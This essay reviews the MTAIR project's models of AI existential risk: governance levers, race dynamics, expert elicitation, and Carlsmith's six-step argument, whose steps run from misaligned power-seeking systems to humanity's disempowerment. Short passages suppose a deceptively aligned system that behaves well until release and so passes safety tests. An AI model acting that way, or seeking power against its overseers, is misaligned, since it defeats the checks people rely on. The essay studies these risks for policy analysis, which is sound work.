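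It would also need a decision node for the government, with an arrow from the safety test results to show what officials know when they decide. The test results should depend on deceptive alignment, because a system that behaves well until its release may pass the tests. Without an arrow from deceptive alignment to the test results, the power would seem to work equally well against deceptive and openly faulty systems.

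Blocking a release doesn't eliminate the system. Suppose half of all HLMIs submitted for release are misaligned, the tests detect 60% of those, and the government blocks every one it detects. The share of submissions that are misaligned and reach the public falls from 50% to 20%. But developers still have the blocked systems, which make up 30% of submissions. If using a misaligned system inside a company is half as dangerous as releasing it, the remaining danger is equivalent to releasing 35%, and blocking achieves only half of its apparent benefit.

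MTAIR's final logic starts from whether misaligned HLMI exists, and the posts don't describe separate nodes for internal use and public release. They also don't describe different jurisdictions, although a developer might move abroad to avoid the power, and foreign developers might never have been subject to it.

### A developer's voluntary pause

A pause by one developer is the hardest of the three to connect to the model because MTAIR doesn't estimate separate dates for individual developers, as it does for technical routes such as deep learning and brain emulation.

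Suppose the leading developer would build HLMI in January 2032 and its closest rival in September 2032. If only the leader pauses for two years, the rival builds the first HLMI and the world gains eight months. If both pause for two years, and nobody else is close, the world gains two years. A user who moved the date of HLMI back by two years would be assuming that everyone else had paused as well.

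Lead time is the existing node closest to a pause by the leading developer, since a pause would use up the leader's advantage. An analyst would have to add dates for individual developers and an arrow from the leader's pause to its rivals' decisions. The analyst should also add an arrow from the pause to safety research, because a developer could move staff from capabilities to safety during the pause.

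*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the strategic part of this problem with two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. The stable outcomes depend on the harm a catastrophe would cause, the gap in capabilities between the states, the winner's advantage and uncertainty about the technology. Racing offers no meaningful gain when the perceived harm from a catastrophe is high enough. But if fear of the other side's first-mover advantage outweighs that harm, both states race, even if they recognise that a race will probably end in ruin.

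Between these extremes, both states may prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but fear that the other will exploit their restraint, so their choice depends on trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses nothing if both pause, 60 units if it pauses alone, and 40 units if it races, whatever the other side does. Pausing is better if the chance that the other side also pauses is above one-third. A verification agreement that raised this chance from 30% to 40% would change the state's best choice from racing to pausing without changing the technology.

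The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also has a case where a frontrunner that fears catastrophe, and would probably win, decides to pause. MTAIR can't produce this result because the user sets the race as an input, before any projects or leads exist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against treating a race as given. Racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but the paper considers such certainty implausible and contends that deterrence and cooperation can influence what the opponent does.

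### When a measure starts and ends

All three measures also need dates. Suppose HLMI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2029 to 2038, and a law halves the risk of catastrophe, but only if it is in force when HLMI arrives. If the law takes effect at the start of 2031 and a new government repeals it at the end of 2034, it covers four of the ten possible years, so it lowers the overall risk by 20%, not 50%.

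Analytica can represent quantities that change over time, so an analyst could add these dates without leaving the software. Repeal would be harder to predict. Governments are more likely to drop a costly law if rivals are catching up or if nothing has gone wrong for years, which may be a sign that the law is working.

### Mapping the disputes first

The team had good reasons to leave most of this out. MTAIR began under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", and its first task was to map disputes about the risk rather than choose between policies. A reader suggested giving the project more money and interns, and a team member agreed that it could use them, because everyone had been busy with other parts of the model and several areas had received too little attention.

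There was also less policy research to work from. *Advanced AI governance* notes that the existing literature is better organised on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals. But people disagree about the problem too. According to Jackson and colleagues, they dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers, and most analyses handle this through narrative instead of explicit probabilities. A clear map of these disagreements would be useful to policymakers even if it included no policies.

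Users could also enter some governance effects by hand. For example, they could estimate the effect of a national HLMI programme by setting the government project variable to true and seeing how much earlier HLMI arrived. This works well when a measure changes one input by a known amount and the arrows downstream of that input are causal.

Entering a policy's effects by hand works badly for the three measures above. A user would have to estimate how a chip rule changes rivals' computing power, the leader's lead and the chance of a race, and enter these changes consistently. By then the user would have done most of the policy analysis outside the model. Entering a legal delay by hand would also wrongly raise the model's estimate of how many breakthroughs remain.

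The omission is also hard to defend given what the project set out to map. Whether a pause would provoke rivals and whether states can trust each other to stop are disputed questions about AI risk, as is whether takeoff will be fast. The sharper arguments of 2025 and 2026 came too late for the team to use, but it already considered races important enough for a top-level module. It could have included these disputes as ordinary variable nodes, without adding decision nodes, costs or named governments.

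## Getting numbers from experts: the elicitation plan and its obstacles

Each variable node in MTAIR needs a probability, as would any new node for whether a pause would provoke rivals. Nobody has built HLMI, so there are no past cases to count. The team planned to use whatever data existed and get the rest by elicitation, a structured method of asking experts for their beliefs.

Manheim's closing post in the 2021 series describes how expert elicitation works in a field where people agree on what depends on what. The modeller draws a graph, asks experts whether its structure is right, and then asks them for a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. A Monte Carlo calculation turns the averaged answers into a forecast. The team didn't think AI risk had that kind of agreement, so it didn't begin by asking for probabilities.

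### Disputed terms and disputed structure

Experts' answers aren't comparable if they understand the question differently. Asking when HLMI will arrive is unhelpful if they have different ideas of HLMI or reject the concept. Mesa-optimisation was harder to ask about, because even researchers who worked on it disagreed about what it meant. The team expected that people who weren't already worried about it would be unable to answer usefully, which would bias the results.

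A later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that this worry was justified. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which MTAIR uses to estimate whether HLMI will seek influence, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Most of them would therefore be confused by a questionnaire that used the term. Surveying only people who already know it would probably over-represent those who are more concerned.

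Experts also disagreed about the structure of the graph. If one person is 50% confident of superintelligence by 2030 and another is 90% confident it won't arrive before 2050, they can put different numbers in the same node. It is harder to find a shared node for someone who thinks AI will be aligned by default and someone who thinks vanishingly few possible AIs are aligned, because they may disagree about which questions matter as well as about the answers.

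Structure may be the larger problem. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), about 40% of the root disagreements over existential risk concern causal models, 26% forecasts, and only 4% definitions. The last figure doesn't show that a survey can safely skip definitions, because people are unlikely to argue about the definition of a term they have never heard of.

The team had run into a similar problem with safety agendas, where it often couldn't find out how an agenda's success was supposed to reduce risk. It decided to study how experts understood the subject before asking them for numbers, and said it did not intend to elicit "correct" answers to questions that rested on disputed assumptions.

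### Pile sorting

The team's main method was pile sorting, which it adapted from sociology and anthropology. A session works as follows:

1. The interviewer gives the participant a set of cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety.
2. The prompt asks the participant to group the cards in a way that seems useful for understanding the terms, and invites them to talk about their reasons and doubts.
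3. The participant can add cards for missing terms, and can duplicate a card that belongs in several groups.
4. The interviewer asks what the terms mean to the participant, why certain cards are together, how the groups relate, and whether other people would agree.
5. The team keeps the final arrangement and its notes on the main questions and uncertainties, and compares them with those from other participants.

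For example, one researcher might put "transparency" next to "deception", as a way of detecting deception, while another might group transparency with ordinary engineering methods. The discussion would show whether they disagreed about what transparency tools do or had just organised the cards differently. A questionnaire based on MTAIR's diagram could easily fail to reveal this, because the diagram already gives transparency a position.

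Pile sorting doesn't show how the cards in a pile are related, and a project that needs a graph needs that information. Two cards in the same pile could be cause and effect, rival explanations or two examples of the same thing. Somebody would still have to draw the graph's arrows from the piles and check them with the experts.

Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were developing the elicitation methods. By the 2021 post, they had tested these within the team but not with outside experts. They had no settled way to summarise the results other than extensive qualitative discussion, because existing methods of analysis mostly suited clearer questions and simpler sorts. A review of past elicitation projects was in progress, and the team hoped to run its own elicitations if the feedback was positive.

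None of the three appears to have published results from pile sorting with outside experts since then. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* mentions "engagement with experts" but no elicited estimates. The 2023 follow-up model used reviewers' estimates of an existing argument instead.

### Who counts as an expert

The team expected to need different experts for different nodes. AI safety researchers seemed best placed to clarify disputed concepts, while other questions might need machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. The team would have to ask several groups some of the questions, in case views differed by field. The experts it most wanted were also likely to be the busiest.

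These examples don't include anyone who studies government. A machine learning researcher may have a well-informed view of how much computing power HLMI needs, but no particular insight into whether a legislature would repeal a licensing law. Getting estimates for the governance levers would have required lawyers, economists and former officials, and probably a separate set of cards.

People who understand a subject well aren't always good at putting probabilities on it, so the team was interested in combining domain experts with generalist forecasters. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested using forecasters as a partial substitute for domain experts. They thought some forecasters with good track records could compete with specialists on certain tasks, but doubted whether this would extend to highly technical questions about AI.

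### Turning disagreement into probabilities

Once all the chosen experts have answered, averaging their answers node by node can produce a forecast that none of them believes. In the following example, a catastrophe occurs only if HLMI is misaligned and then causes it.

| | HLMI is misaligned | Misaligned HLMI causes a catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
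| Average of each node, then multiplied | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both experts put the risk at 9%, but the model gives 25% when it is run on the average of their inputs. A modeller can avoid this discrepancy by running the whole model separately with each expert's numbers and combining the results at the end. MTAIR's plan to let users choose particular experts would have allowed this approach. The plan's other option, a weighted average, could have caused the discrepancy if the team had averaged the experts' inputs rather than the model's results.

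The team also wanted to record how confident experts were in their estimates, since an expert who has studied a question closely and one who has no idea might both say 50%. It considered several ways to represent this difference and hadn't settled on one, but it expected to need distributions over probabilities. The second expert's distribution might run from 5% to 95%. A funder making a single choice by expected value might need only the average, but the spread would help show where further research could change the choice.

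Some experts would give conditional answers. For instance, they might expect one rate of hardware progress if early AI speeds up economic growth and another if it doesn't. The team saw that such an answer provides structure as well as numbers, because it implies that the model needs an arrow from economic growth to hardware.

### Meta-uncertainty

The team used the term "meta-uncertainties" for factors that should affect a decision made with the model but don't correspond to any specific question in it. These included the reliability of long-term forecasting, the reliability of expert elicitation, errors in the model's structure, badly chosen reference classes, cognitive biases and unknown unknowns. The team planned to represent these explicitly. For example, a user who thought long-term forecasting was very unreliable could give less weight to all of the model's conclusions.

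This could change a decision about the earlier grant, which cost 1 unit and cut the chance of a 100-unit loss from 20% to 18%. If the funder has 40% confidence in the model and assumes that the grant does nothing if the model is wrong, the expected reduction is 0.8 percentage points. The grant is then worth 0.8 units, which is less than it costs.

A single discount for the whole model would be too crude for comparing levers. Suppose that, in the model, a research programme reduces risk by 3 points and a law with the same cost reduces it by 2. If the programme's benefit depends on a 20-year forecast that deserves 30% confidence, and the law's benefit depends on a shorter forecast that deserves 60%, the discounted reductions are 0.9 points for the programme and 1.2 for the law, so the law is better. Each lever would need its own discount, which the experts would also have to estimate.

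### How many judgements a lever needs

An expert's overall estimate of the risk doesn't show how to reduce it. Two experts might both put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, even if one thinks a licensing law would halve it and the other thinks the law would have no effect. To include the law in MTAIR, the team would have needed a conditional judgement for each option at every node the law directly affects.

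The number of judgements grows quickly as a node gains parents, which was one of Manheim's objections to large Bayesian networks. A yes-or-no node with four yes-or-no parents needs 16 probabilities (2⁴). Adding a law that a government either passes or doesn't as a fifth parent raises the number to 32, or to 48 if the government can also choose a weaker version. If the yes-or-no law directly affects five such nodes, they need 160 probabilities in total, compared with 80 without the law. Few experts would answer that many questions carefully, and the law is only one of the levers.

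Modellers can reduce the burden with rules that need fewer numbers. In a "noisy OR", each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the result, so four causes need only four probabilities. If two causes are present, with chances of 30% and 50%, the result has a 65% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.5). But this rule doesn't suit measures that work only in combination, such as the transparency tools in the earlier example, which were useless without IDA.

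Averaging is also riskier for levers than for forecasts, because experts can disagree about the direction of an effect. Suppose one expert thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 40% to 20%, and another thinks it would raise the risk from 10% to 20% by driving development underground. Averaging their estimates suggests that the treaty would lower the risk from 25% to 20%, but a government should also want to know that one of the two experts expects it to double the risk.

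### Was the map worth more than the numbers?

The team said its conceptual model might be more valuable than any estimates it could add. It also recognised that the conceptual elicitations might not teach anyone much. It called this a critical question and hoped advisers and decision makers would help answer it.

The map can show that a treaty affects the risk both by delaying HLMI and by making development more secretive, but it cannot show which effect is larger without at least rough numbers.

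However, the numbers don't always have to be accurate. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of harm and still rank the interventions in the same order. For example, one expert might think a law would cut the risk from 50% to 40% and a research programme would cut it to 45%, while another thinks the law would cut it from 5% to 4% and the programme to 4.5%. If the two options cost the same, both experts would prefer the law, though they might disagree about whether either is worth the money. MTAIR could have aimed for rankings like these before it had trustworthy probabilities of catastrophe.

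### SaferAI's stepwise estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent example of what a full elicitation can involve. It sets out a six-step method from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The modellers choose representative scenarios, divide each into parts that experts can estimate, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each part would change as AI improves, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

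SaferAI first applied the method to cyberattacks. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success and each success causes $50,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $1 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage would be $3 million a year.

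The experts answer questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had an AI that could solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty. For each question they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those values. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. The simulation uses one expert's numbers at a time, so it avoids the problem of averaging node by node.

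Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but took only one through the full process with nine human experts. According to SaferAI, the process costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks per scenario. The experts varied widely in how confident they were, and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when the AI was more capable.

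SaferAI tried using language models as simulated experts for the other scenarios. In the scenario with human experts, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but predicted lower quantities. This is a cheap option that the MTAIR team didn't have in 2021, but a language model's estimate of the risk from AI is hard to check without a record of outcomes to compare it with.

Cyberattacks are much easier to estimate than MTAIR's catastrophes because there are past incidents to learn from and SaferAI looked only a year ahead. In one check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. A reviewer would probably struggle to spot a false probability that HLMI will be corrigible by default. Even for cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

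The 2025 methodology was meant to extend to loss of control, but a SaferAI researcher later said the organisation was taking a "very different", more qualitative approach to that risk. This supports the MTAIR team's decision to begin with concepts, although it doesn't show that pile sorting was the right way to study them.

### Asking about the outcome directly

When SaferAI presented its work online, a commenter argued that SaferAI would get better estimates by describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them to estimate the total annual damage. These experts could consider effects that the stepwise model leaves out. For example, profitable attacks might attract many more attackers, and heavy losses might push companies to improve their defences.

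The SaferAI researcher replied that experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. Experts asked about total damage might each imagine a different scenario, which would make it hard to tell whether they disagreed about the facts or had answered different questions. A stepwise model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to protect. The researcher cited older studies that supported breaking questions down, but conceded that combining the answers might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gained.

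The commenter was unconvinced by the argument from agreement, reasoning that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. A model built by the organisers would then hide that disagreement by imposing one structure on everyone.

This objection is stronger for MTAIR, because experts openly disagree about its structure. If the goal is a single estimate of the risk, the commenter is probably right that experts should estimate it directly too, at least as a check. The SaferAI researcher wanted to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the stepwise ones, but lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

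Experts could directly estimate the risk under each policy as well as today's risk, which isn't enough on its own to compare levers. Six policies and a baseline would require seven estimates from each expert, rather than hundreds. The modellers could then use the diagram to investigate why experts disagreed about a policy. They would lose some detail about how each policy works, but they would be much more likely to finish.

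### Conditional forecasts as inputs

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* offers a way to combine the two approaches. An expert first makes a rough estimate of the probability of some final outcome, such as 10%. The expert then considers a related event and estimates the outcome's probability with and without it. For example, if the event has a 20% chance, and the outcome has a 45% chance with it and a 5% chance without it, the revised estimate is 13% (0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5%). The expert can repeat this with other events to build a tree.

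Each expert builds a separate tree, so nobody has to accept the organisers' structure. Experts can then assign their own probabilities to each other's trees to find out whether they disagree about the numbers or about which questions matter. This addresses the MTAIR team's main worry more directly than pile sorting does, since it produces numbers as well as concepts. But there is little evidence that it works. The essay reports only a very small test at a 2023 forecasting event, where participants judged how informative various questions were.

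The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project with 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the risk from AI over the next century. They answered conditional questions about the same final outcome, so the researchers could compare which events mattered most to different participants.

Other researchers have asked a much larger group of experts how risks would change with policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts and 24 risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged the risks under "business as usual" and under "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. They expected the mitigations to reduce the severity of harm, but still put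 the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities above 10%. Comparing scenarios in this way is the right approach for a policy lever, but "pragmatic mitigations" covers too many measures to help a government choose between a licensing law and a research grant.

The wording of such questions matters because an ordinary conditional forecast reflects what a policy's adoption reveals about the world, as well as what the policy causes. Experts estimating the risk of catastrophe if governments sign a treaty to limit AI might give a high number, even if they think the treaty would help, because governments are more likely to sign when AI already looks dangerous. To measure the treaty's effect, the question should be worded so that experts estimate the risk with and without the treaty, holding fixed everything that happened before the signing.

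## The quantitative phase: what was built and what was left out

Asking experts about the risk under each policy takes money and staff time, and the MTAIR team had little of either. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) funded the project for one year. Seven people from APL took part, and nine others worked as volunteers. Most of the volunteers later got some support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute paid for Eth's work, and Englander continued under a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. Lumina's case study on the Analytica website credits seven people with the qualitative analysis, and only Englander was from the APL team.

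The software also limited who could edit the model. Anyone with the file can use the free edition of Analytica to open a model of any size, change its inputs and run it. But the free edition doesn't let people build a model with more than about 100 variables or other objects, so editing the full MTAIR diagram required an expensive licence. A governance researcher could change a probability for free, but had to pay to add a law to the full model and connect it to everything the law would affect. The team offered workarounds to people who wanted to edit only one part.

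### From the map to Carlsmith's argument

The case study describes a second phase of research, in which the team aimed to quantify selected forecasts, risks and scenarios, as well as "the effects of interventions". Englander was working on this with others, including Lumina's chief technology officer, Lonnie Chrisman, and its chief executive, Max Henrion.

The 2023 model was much smaller than the 2021 map. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an Analytica model with about 150 objects, which anyone can run in a web browser. The model follows an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith about "APS" systems, which are AI systems that have advanced capabilities, can plan, and are strategically aware. The user estimates six probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, and the model multiplies them to get the probability of an existential catastrophe.

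| Step | What has to happen | A measure that might make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | APS systems become feasible by a chosen date, such as 2070 | Limits on computing power |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | Making developers liable for harm |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that don't seek power in misaligned ways are much harder to build than superficially useful ones that do | Funding alignment research |
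| High-impact failure | Developers deploy misaligned systems anyway, and these cause enormous damage | Licensing deployment |
| Disempowerment | People fail to stop the systems from taking over completely | Emergency plans for shutting systems down |
| Catastrophe | The takeover destroys or severely curtails humanity's potential | None that is obvious |

The measures in the last column are illustrations and aren't in the model. The model also leaves out the 2021 map's safety agendas, its race between developers and its Investment node. It can represent alignment research only through its single number for alignment difficulty.

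Switching to Carlsmith's argument made it much easier to get numbers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had already asked AI safety researchers to review the argument and give their own estimates for its six steps. The modellers could use these estimates without finishing the elicitation they had planned in 2021.

The MTAIR team regarded the model as a starting point and hoped to compare several models of AI risk as though each were a competing expert. One candidate was the report "Three Pillars for Avoiding AGI Catastrophe", in which survival depends on technical alignment, deployment decisions and coordination. Adding it would have made the last two, both governance questions, central to the analysis, but in 2023 the Carlsmith model was the only detailed one the team had.

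### The reviewers' estimates

Carlsmith's estimates gave a 5% chance of catastrophe. The reviewers' median was 9.15%, but their results varied widely, and a few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

The model can also represent this disagreement as a probability distribution. For each of the six questions, it converts the reviewers' probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, and fits a normal curve to them. Converting back gives a distribution of probabilities between 0% and 100%. The model then draws one probability for each question, multiplies the six together, and repeats this many times.

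In one of the resulting graphs, the risk of catastrophe is above 15% in a tenth of the simulated opinions but below 1% in half of them. The simulated median is surprisingly low compared with the reviewers' median of 9.15%, mostly because multiplying uncertain numbers pulls down the median.

### Why uncertainty seems to lower the risk

A two-step argument shows the effect. Suppose everyone gives each step a 50% chance, so the risk is 25%. Now suppose instead that, for each step, half of people say 10% and half say 90%, and that people's opinions on the two steps are independent.

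| Opinions on the two steps | Share of people | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 25% | 1% |
| 10% and 90%, in either order | 50% | 9% |
| 90% and 90% | 25% | 81% |

The median risk has dropped from 25% to 9%, but the mean is still 25% (0.25 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% + 0.25 × 81%). A low number at either step makes the product low, so most people end up with a low risk. The quarter who give high numbers at both steps end up with a risk of 81%, which keeps the mean at 25%.

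The general rule for two uncertain quantities x and y is:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E is the mean, and cov(x, y) is the covariance, which is positive if x and y tend to be high together. If x and y are independent, the covariance is zero, and the mean of their product depends only on their means, not on their spread. In the 2023 model, the mean of the product falls very slightly as the spread grows, because the model holds the median of each step constant rather than its mean.

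Froolow had argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that allowing for uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimates makes the risk from AI look lower. The 2023 model reproduces this effect, with the median risk falling from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75% as uncertainty increases. But *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* treats the fall as an illusion, because being more uncertain about the danger doesn't reduce it.

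The mean is the right number for making a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a government could eliminate the risk in the two-step example by spending 15 units. The expected loss is 25 units, so the measure is well worth funding. A government that used the median would value the measure at 9 units and reject it, because the median is unaffected by how high the top quarter of people put the risk, which in this example is 81%.

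The median also depends on how someone phrases the argument. Suppose survival requires two things to go right, with the same split of opinion about each. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so the median risk is 91%, although the mean risk is 75%. With this phrasing, more uncertainty appears to increase the risk.

The effect is real for some questions. For example, a similar model multiplies uncertain numbers to estimate how many civilisations we could detect in the galaxy. The probability that there are none depends on how much of the distribution lies below one. More uncertainty puts more of the distribution there, which raises the chance that we are alone.

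A more serious problem is that the 2023 model treats opinions on the six steps as independent. The modellers acknowledged that this assumption is probably wrong. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, the true mean is higher than the model's. In the two-step example, if half the people give 10% for both steps and the other half give 90% for both, the mean risk is 41%.

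### Weighing the argument against outside views

The model also lets users discount Carlsmith's argument as a whole. Taking an "outside view" means judging a prediction by similar cases instead of by its details. For example, users might doubt this prediction because detailed predictions of human extinction have a poor record, or take it seriously because humans displaced many less intelligent species. Users rate how strongly such considerations support the prediction, then choose how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's argument.

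Suppose the six steps of Carlsmith's argument give a risk of 9% and the outside view gives 1%. If the model takes a simple weighted average, a user who gives the argument three times as much weight as the outside view gets a combined estimate of 7%. With equal weights, the estimate is 5%.

These weights would also affect the apparent value of a policy. A law that halved one of Carlsmith's six probabilities would reduce the combined estimate by about 3.4 percentage points with the first set of weights and by 2.25 with the second. That reduction might be too small if the law would also lower the outside-view estimate, which the user has to change separately.

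One of the outside-view arguments, "sleepwalk bias", loosely concerns policy. Sleepwalk bias is the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a disaster once they see it coming. It is a good reason to be less pessimistic, but a government can't use it to decide how to respond, because it concerns only the response to expect from other people.

### What a user can change

A user of the 2023 model can change:

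- the six probabilities;
- which reviewers' estimates to include;
- how much uncertainty to add;
- the ratings for the outside views;
- the weights on all these opinions.

None of these is an intervention, a cost or a list of options for a decision-maker. The model's menus let the user select whose opinion to use. The omission is notable because *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lists estimating the value of mitigation policies among the advantages of building models.

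A user can still represent a policy by changing a probability by hand. Someone who thinks licensing would halve the chance of a high-impact failure can halve that number, which also halves the risk from Carlsmith's argument. But because the model multiplies the argument's six probabilities, halving any other one has the same effect. The model therefore can't show whether licensing is better than alignment research, because the ranking depends entirely on how much the user thinks each measure would change the probability of its own step, which is difficult to estimate.

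Users also have to account for a policy's side effects themselves, as they did with the 2021 map. For instance, someone who expects licensing to weaken the incentive to build APS systems has to change the number for that incentive too. The model leaves out who would pass the law, what it would cost and whether anyone would enforce it.

### Criticisms from a workshop

Several problems that matter for policy came up at a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a research programme that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety.

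The participants wanted to split the step on alignment difficulty into two, separating how hard it is to create an aligned system from how likely people are to build a misaligned one. They also pointed out that the model didn't make clear that detecting misalignment would affect whether developers deploy a system. A government considering mandatory safety tests needs the model to show this link.

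Participants also criticised the model's threshold for a high-impact failure, which is a trillion dollars of damage. They asked whether spending on mitigation or defence should count towards the trillion. If such spending counts, a government that spent a trillion dollars successfully containing a dangerous system would have made a high-impact failure, as the model defines it, more likely.

They also noted that a careful developer might deploy an aligned system and use it for defence while reckless competitors deploy misaligned ones. The 2021 map left out this case too. In other futures, an early accident might provoke a strong response. A user has to average over all these futures to give one number for high-impact failure, although a policy might work well in some and do nothing in others.

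A reader raised a broader objection in an online discussion of whether the economist Tyler Cowen would accept this as a proper mathematical model of AI risk. The reader expected Cowen to want a model that predicts what AI companies, the AIs themselves and perhaps regulators would do from their incentives. A defender of the model replied that equations are the wrong tool for some political questions, and that people estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan, for instance, by running war games and consulting experts.

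The defender is probably right about forecasting a war, but a policy works by changing what people do, and the six steps don't distinguish one company or government from another. War games and expert judgement could supply the numbers for a policy model, but the model would also need to represent the people whose behaviour the policy is meant to change.

### The oil platform precedent

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an encouraging precedent from California, where oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old offshore oil platforms. According to the article, an Analytica model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan, which the state legislature then passed into law almost unanimously.

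The project began in 2008, when the state's Natural Resources Agency and the Ocean Science Trust (2015), a non-profit organisation, invited proposals for a study to "frame future state policy discussion on the alternatives for decommissioned platforms". The modellers therefore knew what decision they were meant to inform and who would read the results.

They also had a short list of options. According to Lumina's *From controversy to consensus*, the main ones were removing the platforms completely, removing them partially and turning the rest into artificial reefs, or leaving them in place for another use. The model scored these options on eight attributes that reflected the stakeholders' concerns. *A multi-attribute decision analysis for decommissioning offshore oil and gas platforms* (Henrion et al., 2015) describes using decision trees to identify the policy strategies and a utility model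 to represent the stakeholders' preferences.

| What a usable lever needs | Oil platform model | 2023 AI risk model |
|---|---|---|
| A named actor | The State of California | None |
| A list of options | Complete removal, partial removal or reuse | None |
| A stated effect | Effects on costs, fishery production, air emissions and other concerns | The user changes a probability by hand |
| A cost or value | Eight attributes, weighted by stakeholders' preferences | None |

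The dispute was also different. Henrion et al. found that disagreements about preferences affected which option came out best much more than uncertainty about outcomes such as cost did. The most important preference was how much people cared about strict compliance with the original leases, which required complete removal. A model can help a lot here, since people can change the weight given to each preference and see whether they would still choose the same option.

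Disputes about AI risk depend much more on what will happen than on what people value. Two people who both want to avoid extinction can still disagree about whether APS systems would cause it, and changing the weights on their values won't settle that. The 2023 model has no way to represent the benefits of AI. Preferences would matter more in a model that included them, because people disagree about how much risk is worth taking for better medicine or faster growth.

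The precedent is also less impressive than it first appears. Henrion et al. say only that the results "played a role" in the decision to pass the law. The Ocean Science Trust reports that legislators altered the bill to reflect some of the study's main findings, including those on cost savings and effects on the marine environment, before the governor signed it in September 2010. But as of February 2026, nobody had converted a platform in state waters into a reef under the law (The Log, 2026). Regulators were only starting an environmental review of how to decommission one of them, Platform Holly. Its operator had gone bankrupt in 2017, according to the Santa Barbara Independent.

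The model helped to change a law, which no model of AI risk in the MTAIR project did. Fifteen years later, the law still hadn't produced any reefs in state waters. An AI policy model that stopped at the passing of a law would leave out this kind of delay, and AI progress might leave much less time for it.

### AMTAIR's automated models

A later project tried to reduce the work this kind of modelling takes. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments about AI into Bayesian networks. Meyer wrote it as a master's thesis in philosophy and economics at the University of Bayreuth.

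In the system's first stage, a language model lists the claims in a text and which claims influence which others. In the second, the system generates a question for every probability the network needs, and a language model answers these from the text, estimating where the author gives no number. Ordinary software does the calculations. Keeping the stages separate lets a person correct the structure before any numbers go in.

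In Meyer's main demonstration, the system turned Carlsmith's argument into a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows within minutes. According to the thesis chapter *AMTAIR*, this might take an expert days by hand. For a different paper, two human readers took four to six hours each and the system took less than two minutes. The readers found very similar structures, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. A probability that a language model extracts from such a text is therefore one of several reasonable readings.

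The extracted numbers also need checking. In an excerpt from the Carlsmith network, humanity has a 20.8% chance of losing power to AI. That loss leads to existential catastrophe 95% of the time, and catastrophe can't happen without it. The risk of catastrophe should therefore be 19.8%, but the excerpt gives it as 5%. The difference would matter for policy, because a measure that cut the risk by three-quarters would lower it by about 4 percentage points if the risk were 5%, and by about 15 if it were 19.8%.

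### How AMTAIR would evaluate a policy

Meyer proposes representing an intervention in such a network either by changing a probability or by adding nodes and arrows, for instance to represent a review board that has to approve risky projects. Users of the 2023 model can already change a probability, but adding nodes would be an improvement, at least in principle, because a new node can affect several parts of the argument at once.

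The worked example is a rule requiring developers to get a safety certificate before deploying a system. Without the rule, there is a 70% chance that they deploy a misaligned system. Meyer suggests, judging by similar rules in other fields, that certification might be 80–90% effective, which would lower the chance to 10–20%. The risk of catastrophe then falls from about 5% to 1.2%.

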